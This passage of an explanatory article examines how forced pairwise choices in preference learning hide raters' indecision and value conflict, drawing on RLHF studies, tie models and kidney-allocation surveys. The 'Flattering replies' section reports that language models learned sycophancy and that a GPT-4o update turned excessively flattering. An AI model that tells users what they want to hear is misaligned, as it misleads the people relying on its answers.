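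Each rater therefore had one main criterion at a time, and nobody judged the same pair by both. Anthropic combined the two sets to train a single reward model. Bai and colleagues reported a tension between the two goals, which larger reward models handled better. The proportions of the two sets, which the developers chose, could still affect the balance.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the judgments more fully by having raters compare the same two replies once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. On the question about sleeping tablets, our rater could choose A as more helpful and B as more harmless without having to resolve the conflict. Raters agreed with one another about 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on harmlessness, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

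This improvement is evidence that mixing criteria in one comparison makes raters less likely to agree. It doesn't show that individual raters were torn. If one rater always puts usefulness first and another always puts safety first, they will disagree on the overall question and agree on the separate ones, though neither feels any conflict.

The trade-off still has to happen somewhere. Dai and colleagues trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then trained the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping average harm below a limit. Suppose the two models give these scores:

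| | Helpfulness | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 3 | 1.5 |
| Reply B | 1 | −1 |

During training, the method multiplies harm by a weight and subtracts the result from helpfulness. Reply A has the higher total if the weight is below 0.8, and reply B does if it is above 0.8. The algorithm adjusts the weight to keep harm within a limit set by the developers. Rating helpfulness and harm separately therefore leaves the trade-off between them to the developers instead of the raters.

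When raters score usefulness and danger separately, a developer can publish and defend a limit on danger, whereas nobody can inspect how raters privately weighed the two across thousands of comparisons. But separate ratings also discard information, because a rater who is sure that the danger outweighs the usefulness in a particular case has no way to say so.

### One score for mixed criteria

When developers fit one score to judgments made by different criteria, without recording which criterion applied, the score ranks the options by a version of the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points for every rival it beats. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for data with "hidden context", their term for anything that affects an answer but is missing from the data, such as who the rater was or which goal the rater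 had in mind.

To see what this means, add a third reply to the question about sleeping tablets. Reply C refuses to discuss medicines at all. By helpfulness, the rater ranks the replies A, B, C. By safety, the ranking is B, C, A, because C at least gives no dosing advice but leaves the user free to stop suddenly. The rater goes by helpfulness on 60% of questions and by safety on the other 40%, and judges each pair 100 times:

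| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | – | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Reply B | 40 | – | 100 | 140 |
| Reply C | 40 | 0 | – | 40 |

A rater might choose reply A over reply B 60% of the time and also prefer A to reply C, but choose B over C every time. If B's wins over C give it more wins in total than A, a Bradley-Terry model gives B the highest score and predicts that the rater will choose A over B only about 42% of the time. If the developers had left C out, A would have scored higher than B. The order of A and B therefore depends on how often the rater compares them with C, a reply that nobody ranks first.

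The result may be welcome here, since B satisfies both values fairly well, and the Borda count often favours such compromises. But neither the rater nor the developer chose to use the Borda count, and it can favour a different reply when the mix of comparisons changes.

The table would look the same if 60% of raters always judged by helpfulness and 40% always judged by safety. A developer who has only one anonymous click per pair can't tell disagreement between people from conflict within one person.

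### Asking the same rater again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a small test in which ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of their earlier pairs again, without seeing their previous answers. None of the original answers was a tie.

| First answer | Preferred the same reply again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
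| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

If all the changes were reversals and participants were equally unstable on every pair, a 68% match would mean they went against their usual answer about 20% of the time. The true rate of reversal may be lower, because participants could also answer "about the same" the second time. With only ten participants, the difference between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance.

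Even when people had expressed a strong preference, they failed to repeat it about a quarter of the time. They were judging answers to their own questions, and the answers used their own memories, so they are unlikely to have known too little about what they wanted. The researchers had also selected pairs that differed substantially, which makes indifference a less likely explanation. A participant could easily want a personal answer one day and find it intrusive three days later. Error and a change of mind remain possible, and comparing people's optional notes from the two sessions might help distinguish these explanations.

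This instability limits how accurately a reward model can predict people's preferences. The study's model correctly predicted 72.8% of the clear preferences, close to the 73.9% of strong preferences that people themselves repeated.

Raters can also disagree with one another while each is consistent. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people how similar two replies were, then repeated some pairs after a long delay with the replies in reverse order. Individual raters were highly consistent, but agreement between raters was much weaker, at 0.33 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Judging similarity is a different task from choosing the better reply, but the result shows why developers shouldn't use agreement between raters to measure how settled each rater's judgments are.

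### Defending a choice they did not make

Raters' explanations of their choices may not show that they endorse them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found that people will often explain a choice they never made. The study adapted a method from psychology in which an experimenter secretly swaps a person's chosen option for the rejected one. In the original version, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

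Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After some of their choices, Wu showed them a new page with one reply labeled as their selection and asked them to justify the choice. For four of the 20 pairs, the labeled reply was the one they had rejected. Participants objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown a muddled reply that called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

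The experiment probably understates how often people noticed the swaps. The page showed only one reply, so participants had to rely on memory, and they may have suspected a technical fault without mentioning it. Language models coded the justifications and counted a swap as detected only if the participant said explicitly that the reply wasn't their choice. Some participants gave reasons that fitted the reply they had actually chosen, and 40% showed some awareness of the swaps during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards.

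Wu concludes that the answers used in training don't reflect stable preferences. The swaps alone can't establish this, because they happened after the rater had chosen, and ordinary data collection would already have recorded that choice. The experiment does show that a rater's explanation is weak evidence of endorsement, since people can give one for either reply. A torn rater might do so sincerely, having seen good reasons on both sides, while an indifferent rater might make something up. Comparing how often raters notice swaps on pairs they found easy and hard would help distinguish these cases, especially if they had described the reasons for each reply beforehand.

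In a separate experiment, Wu reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs to see how unstable answers might affect a reward model. Reversing 10% at random lowered the accuracy of the smaller of two models on new pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer would be unlikely to notice. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the closest scores changed, on about 40% of test pairs, which response the smaller model scored higher, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the 30% with the widest gaps.

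We would expect torn raters to be inconsistent on close pairs, so this result suggests that their answers could have a large influence. But torn raters don't reverse every close answer. If they choose each reply half the time, their answers cancel out on average, whereas Wu's reversals consistently trained the model on the opposite of the original labels. If a rater has no ranking of the two replies, there is also no correct label to reverse.

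### Flattering replies

A rater may have a stable preference that they would still reject on reflection. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this kind of problem in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a study of replies that tell users what they want to hear. They found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views, and sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one.

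In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the chatbot excessively flattering. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such feedback can favour more agreeable replies.

This evidence shows what people choose and, in OpenAI's case, what the company later regretted. It doesn't show whether the people who chose flattering replies would take those choices back. Some may have missed an error in the flattering reply and would switch if someone pointed it out. Others may have noticed the error but thought that a nervous student, for example, needed encouragement more than correction. For this second group, kindness conflicts with accuracy, and they may stand by their choice. A researcher could distinguish the two groups by revealing the error and asking the same raters to choose again.

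It also matters whether people judge replies to their own prompts or to someone else's, a question Lambert mentions as inspired by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Having somebody else judge the replies could reduce flattery, because people find praise for a stranger's poem less appealing than praise for their own. But that person also knows less about what the writer wanted, so *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had people judge replies to their own questions.

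### How people and models handle indecision

If training discards signs of conflict, finished models might be more decisive than the people they learned from. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on choices between kidney patients. They took 14 pairs of patients from an earlier survey of people and put them to several language models 60 times each. Nine of the pairs differed in only one feature.

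The less common answer to each pair made up 17.31% of human answers on average, compared with 0.24% to 6.19% for the models. These figures are weak evidence about conflict within a person, because the human answers came from many people, while each model's answers came from asking the same model repeatedly.

When they could also choose an option such as flipping a coin, people did so much more often than the models, which usually still picked a patient. Additional training on a small set of human decisions made the models express more indecision, but it didn't fully match the cases where people were undecided.

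These results fit the earlier calculation in which a 60:40 split became 98:2. But Dickerson and colleagues tested finished models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and didn't compare them before and after training on preferences. Other parts of training, or the wording of the question, could also explain the models' decisiveness. Today's leading models are newer and may behave differently.

Making a model's answers more varied may not solve the problem. Wang points out that a model may give two options equal probability because it lacks information, because the options are equally good, or because the values behind them conflict. A model that picks each of two patients half the time reproduces a torn person's inconsistency without identifying the choice as hard.

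### Replacing preferences with richer accounts of value

Some researchers think that even better comparisons would be the wrong target. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people build preferences out of reasons and values, and that a score records only the result. In their account, a person evaluates the options by several values, combines these evaluations where possible, and then decides. Combining them can leave some pairs of options unranked, such as poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom.

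They propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. In the case of the sleeping tablets, a standard might require the chatbot to explain the danger of stopping suddenly and to ask about the dose before suggesting any schedule. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) similarly criticizes current training methods for treating preferences as uniform and unchanging.

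In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) add that preferences mix values with impulses, habits and social pressure. Two people who put their careers before their relationships look alike in preference data, even if one is ambitious and the other is giving in to pressure. They think writing values down as plain text doesn't solve this. For example, an instruction to be helpful doesn't settle whether a chatbot should give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the concepts.

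They propose instead "thick models of value", which record what a value is for, how it relates to other values and why a person holds it. One example is Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interview is meant to get past slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice" to what people would pay attention to when choosing their words, such as whether a reply is supportive.

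This could help people with conflicting values in a way that comparisons can't. Edelman and colleagues suggest that when honesty conflicts with tact, a broader value such as respect for the other person may explain when each should come first. Our rater might similarly decide that usefulness and caution both serve the aim of helping this user stop safely. The rater might then prefer a reply that asks about the dose before giving advice, a preference that a choice between A and B would not have revealed.

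But there may not always be a broader value to find. Sartre's student was torn between staying with his mother and going to war, and it is hard to see what would settle the matter for him. An interviewer could also lead people towards a neat answer. Edelman and colleagues warn that long conversations with an AI system make it hard to tell what users wanted from suggestions they merely accepted, and interviews by a language model carry the same risk. In their comparison of approaches, they themselves describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

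Wang objects that standards for a role can conflict just as values can. A good assistant should both respect the user's wishes and protect the user from harm, and these two aims can conflict just as they did for the rater. Wang also thinks the alternatives tend to rely on experts, which makes them less democratic than data from ordinary people's choices. Wang expects developers to keep using preference data because it is so abundant.

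Developers have good reason to rely on comparisons for many tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can work in narrow settings without sharp dilemmas, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people usually know how to trade quality against cost, or correctness against length. If one of two answers to a maths problem is right and clearly written and the other is wrong, the developer learns nearly everything that matters from the rater's choice, and interviewing the rater about their values would only add expense.

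Developers could therefore use comparisons for most questions and save fuller interviews for those that involve a serious conflict. But those questions may be hard to find. Edelman and colleagues point out that to learn whether someone values integrity, a researcher must know to ask about cases in which telling the truth would be unkind or keeping a promise would be difficult. A random sample of everyday requests might contain very few such cases.

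## Learning methods that record indecision

Letting people say they can't decide is one way to find the questions that involve a serious conflict. Statisticians have had models that allow a third answer since the 1960s, and a few researchers now use such answers to teach AI systems what people want.

### Adding a tie to the Bradley-Terry model

In 1967, P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model with a number θ, which is at least 1 and sets how readily a person calls a tie. With d again for the score of A minus the score of B:

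P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + θe^(−d))

P(B chosen) = 1 / (1 + θe^(d))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A chosen) − P(B chosen)

If θ is 1, ties never happen and the model is the same as Bradley and Terry's. If θ is 2 and A and B have equal scores, the chances of a win for A, a win for B and a tie are one in three each. If θ is still 2 but A's score is 2 higher than B's, the chances are 79% for A, 6% for B and 15% for a tie.

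Roger Davidson proposed an alternative in 1970, in which the chance of a tie depends on the geometric mean of the other two chances:

P(tie) = ν × √(P(A chosen) × P(B chosen))

When ν is 1, equal scores again give each of the three answers a one in three chance. When A's score is 2 higher than B's, the chances are 67% for A, 9% for B and 24% for a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts both models to DPO, the training method described earlier, and notes that the two models treat wins and ties similarly.

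Among people who are equally ready to call ties, the chance of a tie in both models depends only on d. The torn person with weights of 4 and 4 and the nearly indifferent person with weights of 0.1 and 0.1 both have a d of 0, so the models give them the same chance of a tie. A designer who fits a tie model can learn that someone has no decisive answer, but not whether that person is torn or nearly indifferent.

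*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) examines what happens when raters who would have called a tie have to choose. In one example, from Anthropic's early training data, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One reply asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of programme they are looking for. Ten reward models gave the two replies almost equal scores on average, and it is hard to imagine a rater preferring either.

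Liu and colleagues assume that raters follow Rao and Kupper's model and toss a coin when they consider two replies tied but can't report a tie. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to those answers underestimates the gap between the replies' scores, though the better reply still scores higher. If θ, the tie parameter in Rao and Kupper's model, is 2, a true gap of 1 appears as about 0.90. If θ is 5, it appears as 0.58. They propose correcting for this during training.

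In their experiments, language models trained with the tie model did better than those trained without it. However, the ties came from other language models, because there is little data with ties from human raters. *Reward Lightning* (2026) applies the same kind of model to video generation, where it brings the scores of tied clips closer together while keeping the scores of clear winners well above those of the losers.

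Moving the scores closer together is right for the two questions about running. For the rater who was torn over the sleeping tablets, it is better than producing the riskier reply 98% of the time. But equal scores only keep the two replies in the same ratio as before training, and the rater never chose that ratio either.

### A kidney survey with a coin

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested whether undecided people choose at random when they have to pick. They recruited two groups online and showed them 15 pairs of kidney patients who differed in age, drinking and number of young dependants. The 62 people in one group could choose either patient or "flip a coin", while the 60 in the other had to choose a patient.

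People who could flip a coin did so in 275 of their 930 answers, or about 30%. McElfresh and colleagues then compared two ways of counting those answers with what the other group did when forced to choose:

| | Share of votes for the more popular patient in each pair |
|---|---|
| Coin flips left out | 89% |
| Coin flips counted as half a vote for each patient | 77% |
| Forced choices by the other group | 83% |

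Both methods' results differed from the forced choices by a statistically significant amount. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the answers that would have been coin flips went to the more popular patient when people had to choose. Many undecided people therefore seem to have leaned one way, contrary to the assumption that they choose at random.

On one pair, 35 people in the group allowed to flip a coin did so, 22 chose the more popular patient and 5 chose the other. In the group forced to choose, 54 of 60 chose the more popular patient. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those 60 answers would put that patient about 2.2 ahead in log-odds, which looks like a strong preference, even though more than half of the people who could avoid choosing did so.

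McElfresh and colleagues describe a choice between two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker when forced to choose, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. The extra drink was a reason to favor the lighter drinker, but too small a reason to decide who gets a kidney. Forced choices make people nearly unanimous on the basis of such a small reason, which the researchers suggest could bias the data against people who drink slightly more than average.

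The coin is an imperfect measure of indecision, though, because some people may have flipped it to be fair or to avoid responsibility. Different people also voted in each group, so the votes can't show how any one person would have answered both versions.

### Five explanations for flipping the coin

In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues tried to find out why individuals flip the coin. They gave 132 people 40 randomly generated pairs each. Twenty-six people never used the coin. For each of the other 106, the researchers fitted several models to half of the answers and tested them on the rest. Five of the models represent different explanations:

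| The person flips the coin when | Best model for |
|---|---|
| The two patients' scores are close | 29 people |
| Both patients have high scores | 22 |
| The two patients' scores are far apart | 11 |
| Both patients have low scores | 8 |
| Neither patient is better on every feature | 0 |

A neural network was best for 30 people, a standard model without these explanations for five, and random answering for one. The researchers concluded that no single explanation fits everybody. They were surprised that some people seemed to flip the coin when one patient had a much higher score, and they had no firm explanation.

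The differences were small, and each model had only 20 answers to learn from. Judging by the median results, the close-scores model gave people's actual answers a probability of about 43%, compared with 39% for the model based on conflicting features and 33% for guessing among the three options.

The failure of the model in the last row of the table is evidence against its very strict definition of value conflict, but not against the idea that value conflict explains indecision. When three features vary at random, one patient is better on all three only about a quarter of the time. In its simplest form, the model therefore predicts that a person will flip a coin on about three pairs out of four, even if one patient is forty years younger and has just one more drink a day. Adjusting a threshold can loosen this, but the prediction still depends only on the feature on which a patient does worst.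 McElfresh and colleagues say that other definitions of conflict are possible.

### Keeping two scores for each question

Flanigan and Si define conflict in a way that they describe as a blend of the two explanations that did best in that study, close scores and high scores on both sides. As mentioned at the start, they keep separate tallies of the considerations for A and for B. They then calculate two quantities:

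strength = evidence for A + evidence for B

decisiveness = evidence for A − evidence for B

A person is indifferent if the strength is below a first threshold. Otherwise, they are conflicted if the decisiveness, ignoring its sign, is less than a second threshold multiplied by the strength. In all other cases, they prefer the option with more evidence. With both thresholds at 0.25:

| Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Strength | Decisiveness | Decisiveness needed | Result |
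|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.21 | Conflict |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – | Indifference |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.15 | Prefers A |

A score model uses only the decisiveness, which is the same in the first two rows. At a consistency of 10, as in the food-parcel example, it predicts that each person will choose A 62% of the time. At the same consistency, Flanigan and Si's model predicts that the person in the first row will report a conflict 77% of the time, choose A 16% of the time and choose B 7% of the time. It predicts that the person in the second row will always report indifference.

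The second threshold multiplies the strength, so a person needs a wider gap to decide when more is at stake. With the threshold at 0.25, the stronger side must have at least five thirds as much evidence as the weaker one. If the evidence for B is 0.40, raising the evidence for A from 0.45 to 0.50 leaves the person torn, and they won't settle on A until the evidence for it reaches about 0.67. This reproduces the small-improvement test, in which an extra year of life isn't enough to resolve the choice.

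Flanigan and Si's formula for conflict is the same as Rao and Kupper's formula for ties, except that the tendency to call a tie grows with the total evidence. The test suggested earlier, which raises the stakes on both sides but keeps the score difference the same, would distinguish the two models. Rao and Kupper's model predicts that the rate of indecision would stay the same, while Flanigan and Si's predicts that it would rise.

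The model also explains the choice between patients who differ by one drink. All the evidence favors one patient, but there is so little of it that the person choosing is indifferent. They can give the same answer every time they are forced to choose and still not mind who gets the kidney.

### Simulated people who have to choose

Flanigan and Si used simulations to study how forced choices affect people with these conflicts. Each case had five candidates for some benefit, described by five features between 0 and 1. The simulated person gave each feature a weight, and the weights added up to 1. The computer estimated those weights from the person's choices between two candidates. They repeated this for 40 simulated people with randomly drawn weights and set both thresholds at 0.25.

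The computer assumed that everyone followed a Bradley-Terry model. The simulated people did so when they had a clear preference, but when they were conflicted or indifferent they used one of three other methods:

| Method when undecided | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Go by the most important value that gives a clear answer | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the candidate most like oneself | 2.6% | 39% |

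Average regret is the learned rule's typical loss from picking the wrong candidate, as a percentage of the typical gap between the best and worst candidates. Worst-case regret is the rule's largest possible loss, as a percentage of the largest possible gap.

The errors in the weights were between 14% and 24% of the maximum. For example, if a person's true weights on two features were 0.6 and 0.4 and the computer learned 0.75 and 0.25, the error would be 15%. People who went by their most important value made that value look even more important in 38 of 40 runs. People who picked the candidate most like themselves pulled the learned weights towards their own features in 35 of 40 runs.

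These habits resemble those described in the kidney interviews, where some participants decided by a single feature and some parents worried about favouring parents. A designer trying to learn how much people value each feature could therefore be badly misled. The learned rule still made good choices on average, because modest errors in the weights usually change the result only when candidates are close. But in a kidney exchange, a rule that does well on average can make a bad choice for an individual patient.

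### Simulated people who report indecision

In a second set of simulations, Flanigan and Si let people report that they were undecided and gave the computer a model that could use those reports. They compared this with two alternatives. In one, people always chose exactly as a Bradley-Terry model predicts, which is the ideal case for forced choice. In the other, people could decline to choose, but the computer threw those answers away. With both thresholds at 0.4:

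| | Error in the weights after 100 questions (maximum 2) | Average regret after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of indecision used | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| Ideal forced choices | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Undecided answers dropped | 0.34 | 1.8% |

With reports of indecision, the error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions, which is a realistic number to ask one person. Raising the thresholds to 0.6 made the method that dropped undecided answers much worse, with an error of 0.62, while the method that used them stayed at 0.012. The dropped answers come from the cases in which the person's values are finely balanced, so they aren't a random sample. Researchers who train a reward model on clear preferences alone, as in the study of chatbot memory, take a similar risk.

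"I can't decide" can teach the computer more than a choice does, because it sets both an upper and a lower limit on the weight a person gives to something, while a choice sets only one. For example, a person might care only about years of life and children. Patient A is ahead by 0.5 on years, and Patient B is ahead by 0.5 on children. If the person chooses A and always follows the evidence, the computer learns that their weight on years is more than 0.5. If they say they are torn and the threshold is 0.25, the weight must be between 0.375 and 0.625.

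Learning worked almost as well with a single "undecided" button as with separate buttons for conflict and indifference, although separate buttons would help the designer decide what to do afterwards. The results held when the computer had to learn each person's thresholds as well as their weights. Ideal forced choices did better only when the thresholds were so high that people were undecided about nearly everything.

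However, in the simulations the computer was given the five features that mattered, and every value was separable, so none concerned the overall pattern of decisions. Simulated people reported indifference whenever the strength was below the threshold and never otherwise, but real people are unlikely to have such an exact threshold. The computer also chose each question to be as informative as possible, and Flanigan and Si accept that the benefits may be smaller when questions come up at random.

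### Pressing "undecided" to avoid effort

Flanigan and Si also warn that people may overuse an "undecided" button because it saves them from thinking. If a person presses it whenever they are tired, the computer will wrongly infer that their values are finely balanced.

McElfresh and colleagues' data make careless clicking an unlikely explanation for most of the coin flips. The number of people who flipped the coin ranged from 7 of 62 on one pair to 35 of 62 on another, so people were responding to the patients. The model in which a person flips the coin at a fixed rate and otherwise chooses at random was the best one for only one of 106 people. However, people may still have used the coin to avoid the hardest questions.

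Forced choice doesn't stop people from saving effort either. Someone who looks only at years of life gives answers that look decisive, so the designer is less likely to notice the shortcut than if the same person had pressed "undecided" forty times.

Surveys can also make the "undecided" button less tempting by asking anyone who presses it which patient they would pick if they had to. Liu and colleagues use this two-step procedure in their theory to compare data with and without ties. It would give designers both the indecision and the forced choice, and "undecided" would no longer be the quickest answer. But too many follow-up questions might push torn people into claiming a preference.

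A useful check would be to include a few easy pairs, in which one patient is better off on every feature the respondent cares about. Indecision about these pairs probably doesn't come from conflicting values. The respondent may be avoiding effort or may believe that every patient deserves an equal chance, and the survey should ask which.

### Learning several objectives at once

Flanigan and Si's simulations start from a known list of features. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) try to learn the underlying objectives from the comparisons. A person sees two sequences of behaviour, such as two ways of driving a route, and can prefer either one, call them equivalent or call them incomparable.

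The person's preferences then form a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. Drago and colleagues represent it with several utilities instead of one. Their model scores each possible answer by how the two drives differ on every objective, and the person is more likely to give an answer with a higher score. The scores for preferring either drive depend on the sum of the differences, the score for "equivalent" is constant, and the score for "incomparable" rises as the differences become more spread out.

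With one choice of settings, the model makes these predictions for a person who cares about speed and safety:

| First drive compared with second | Prefers first | Prefers second | Equivalent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 better on speed, 3 worse on safety | 1% | 1% | 4% | 94% |
| Same on both | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 3 better on both | 84% | 0% | 11% | 4% |

The differences add up to 0 in each of the first two rows, so a model given only that sum could not distinguish the two rows.

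This flexibility makes learning harder. When a person calls two drives incomparable, the answer doesn't show whether the first was faster and less safe or the other way round. Drago and colleagues prove that because of this symmetry, no model with the behaviour they want can have a convex loss. A training method that keeps reducing the error ends up at the best possible fit if the loss is convex, but it can get stuck at a worse fit if the loss isn't.

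The learned utilities lead to a Pareto front, the set of driving styles that no other style beats on every objective. No single style is best, so someone still has to choose from the set, but they can see how much speed they would give up for a given gain in safety.

The method requires designers to know how many objectives the person has. It also treats "incomparable" as a conflict between objectives, although Drago and colleagues recognise that people may give this answer because the question is ambiguous or information is missing. Some participants in the kidney interviews were unsure because they lacked information, and this model would classify their request for more as a conflict. The main results are theorems, so they don't show whether people would use the four answers as modelled.

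### Models of how people process features

Some answers look inconsistent because the model misrepresents how people read the descriptions. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins and colleagues, 2025) is part of a body of research on modeling how people do this. According to Flanigan and Si, this research includes weighted sums, rules of thumb, and models in which people first process each feature and then apply a fixed rule to compare the results.

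The participants who ignored waiting time until it reached about five years show why this is useful. Someone like them sees no difference between waits of one year and four years, but a large difference between four years and seven. Both gaps are three years, so a model with a fixed weight per year counts them equally. The fitted weight will be too high for the first pair and too low for the second, and the person's answers will seem noisier than they are. A model that first converts waiting time into "under five years" or "five years or more" could fit that person's answers perfectly.

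Better models of this kind would help designers avoid mistaking a sensible rule for indecision. But a model that reduces the comparison to a single score can't record conflict. Designers could combine the two ideas by processing the features first and then keeping separate tallies of the evidence for each patient.

### Choosing questions when answers are unstable

Flanigan and Si's simulations relied on active learning, in which the computer uses a person's earlier answers to choose the next question. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), ran simulations to test how well active learning works when people are less predictable. They compared two active methods with asking random questions, using 50 simulated people in each setting and up to 50 questions per person.

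In some simulations, people changed how they decided partway through. Some went from weighing many features to using only the most important one, as some participants in the kidney surveys seemed to do, and others switched to entirely new weights. With five features, the better active method usually recovered. When people simplified after 10 questions, it overtook random questioning within about 10 more. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods were often no better than random questioning, and sometimes worse, because they were still choosing questions to refine an outdated model of the person.

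The benefit of active learning also depended on the type of inconsistency. The better active method kept its advantage when people had fixed weights and made random errors on close calls. But when people's weights varied slightly from question to question, active learning was no better than random questioning in almost every setting. Varying weights are a reasonable description of a torn person who thinks more about the child on one question and more about the years of life on the next, so active learning may lose its advantage with the people whose values conflict most.

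Using the wrong type of model caused similar problems. When simulated people followed if-then rules or used features missing from the model, active learning had little or no advantage over randomly chosen questions.

One of the two active methods always selects the pair that its current model scores as closest. A conflicted person therefore gets one difficult question after another, with no easy ones to show whether they are paying attention. Keswani and colleagues didn't let their simulated people report indecision, and Flanigan and Si didn't let theirs change their weights, so neither study shows how active learning performs when people do both. Until somebody tests this, it would be sensible to mix in some random questions and repeat a few earlier ones, which would reveal a change that the questions selected by the method might miss.

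### Asking about values before asking for comparisons

All of these methods infer a person's values from their answers. Flanigan and Si suggest asking for the values first, in a procedure they call priority-aware learning. The person describes in words how the system should and shouldn't behave. The computer turns each statement into a formula that rates decision rules, then uses comparisons to learn how much weight each value has. After some answers, it asks the person to explain their choice. If the explanation includes a new value, the computer adds it and reinterprets the earlier answers.

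This could help with the person who wanted to divide the food parcels equally. A program that included both equality and family as possible values could calculate in advance that questions about single parcels would reveal nothing about how much weight the person gives to equality, and have the person compare whole rules instead.

Putting values into formulas is the difficult part. Take someone who wants an automated vehicle to save as many people as possible. One formula could rate a rule by how often it saves the larger group, while another could reject any rule that ever fails to. The two formulas give the same verdict on a perfect rule but different verdicts on one that saves the larger group 99% of the time, and the person may never have considered the difference. Flanigan and Si propose that the computer keep several possible formulas and ask further questions when the choice between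 them would affect the result. They don't think people have exact numbers in mind for every possible rule, and argue that a rough version of someone's own values is better than a precise model that leaves those values out.

The list may be incomplete or insincere, but people can read it. A person who sees "dependent children: no weight" can object, but could not spot the same mistake in a set of scores. Flanigan and Si haven't tested the procedure on real people, so it is unclear how often people would correct such mistakes.

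### What to do when the preference is undecided

A system that has learned from undecided answers will sometimes have no preference to act on. It must first determine whether the person is torn or whether it has too little data about them. In the earlier example, the person was torn if their weight on years of life was between 0.375 and 0.625. If the data only place the weight between 0.1 and 0.9, the person may or may not be torn, and the system should collect more comparisons. If the data place it between 0.49 and 0.51, the person is torn, and more comparisons won't resolve the conflict.

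Benavoli and colleagues study a game in which a system can act, leave the decision to a person or do nothing. They prove that when the person's answers are imperfect, the system will remain under human supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what the person wants. This is a good reason to avoid systems that produce a single best guess. But representing uncertainty isn't enough for conflicted people, because the system's uncertainty can shrink while their conflict remains. A system that consulted people only when its estimate of how they weigh their values was uncertain would stop consulting them once it had established that they were torn.

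When the person is indifferent, the system can choose whatever is cheapest or easiest. Flanigan and Si add that indifference shows where someone has room to compromise with others. When the person is conflicted, the system should normally return the decision to them with the considerations on each side and any new options that might satisfy both values.

A donated kidney won't stay usable for a week while someone reflects, and a hospital may have too many close cases to refer them all. Designers should therefore ask people in advance what the system should do when they are torn. Some may want a committee to decide, while others may prefer a lottery or accept a fixed tie-breaker such as waiting time. A person who can't rank Patient A and Patient B may still have a settled view about how to choose between them.

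Any fallback should apply only to options that the person hasn't ranked below another available option. If they prefer A+ to A but can't rank either against B, a lottery should include A+ and B but not A. The system should also record that the choice came from the fallback. Otherwise, someone who later trains a model on the system's decisions will count a lottery result as a preference for the winning patient.
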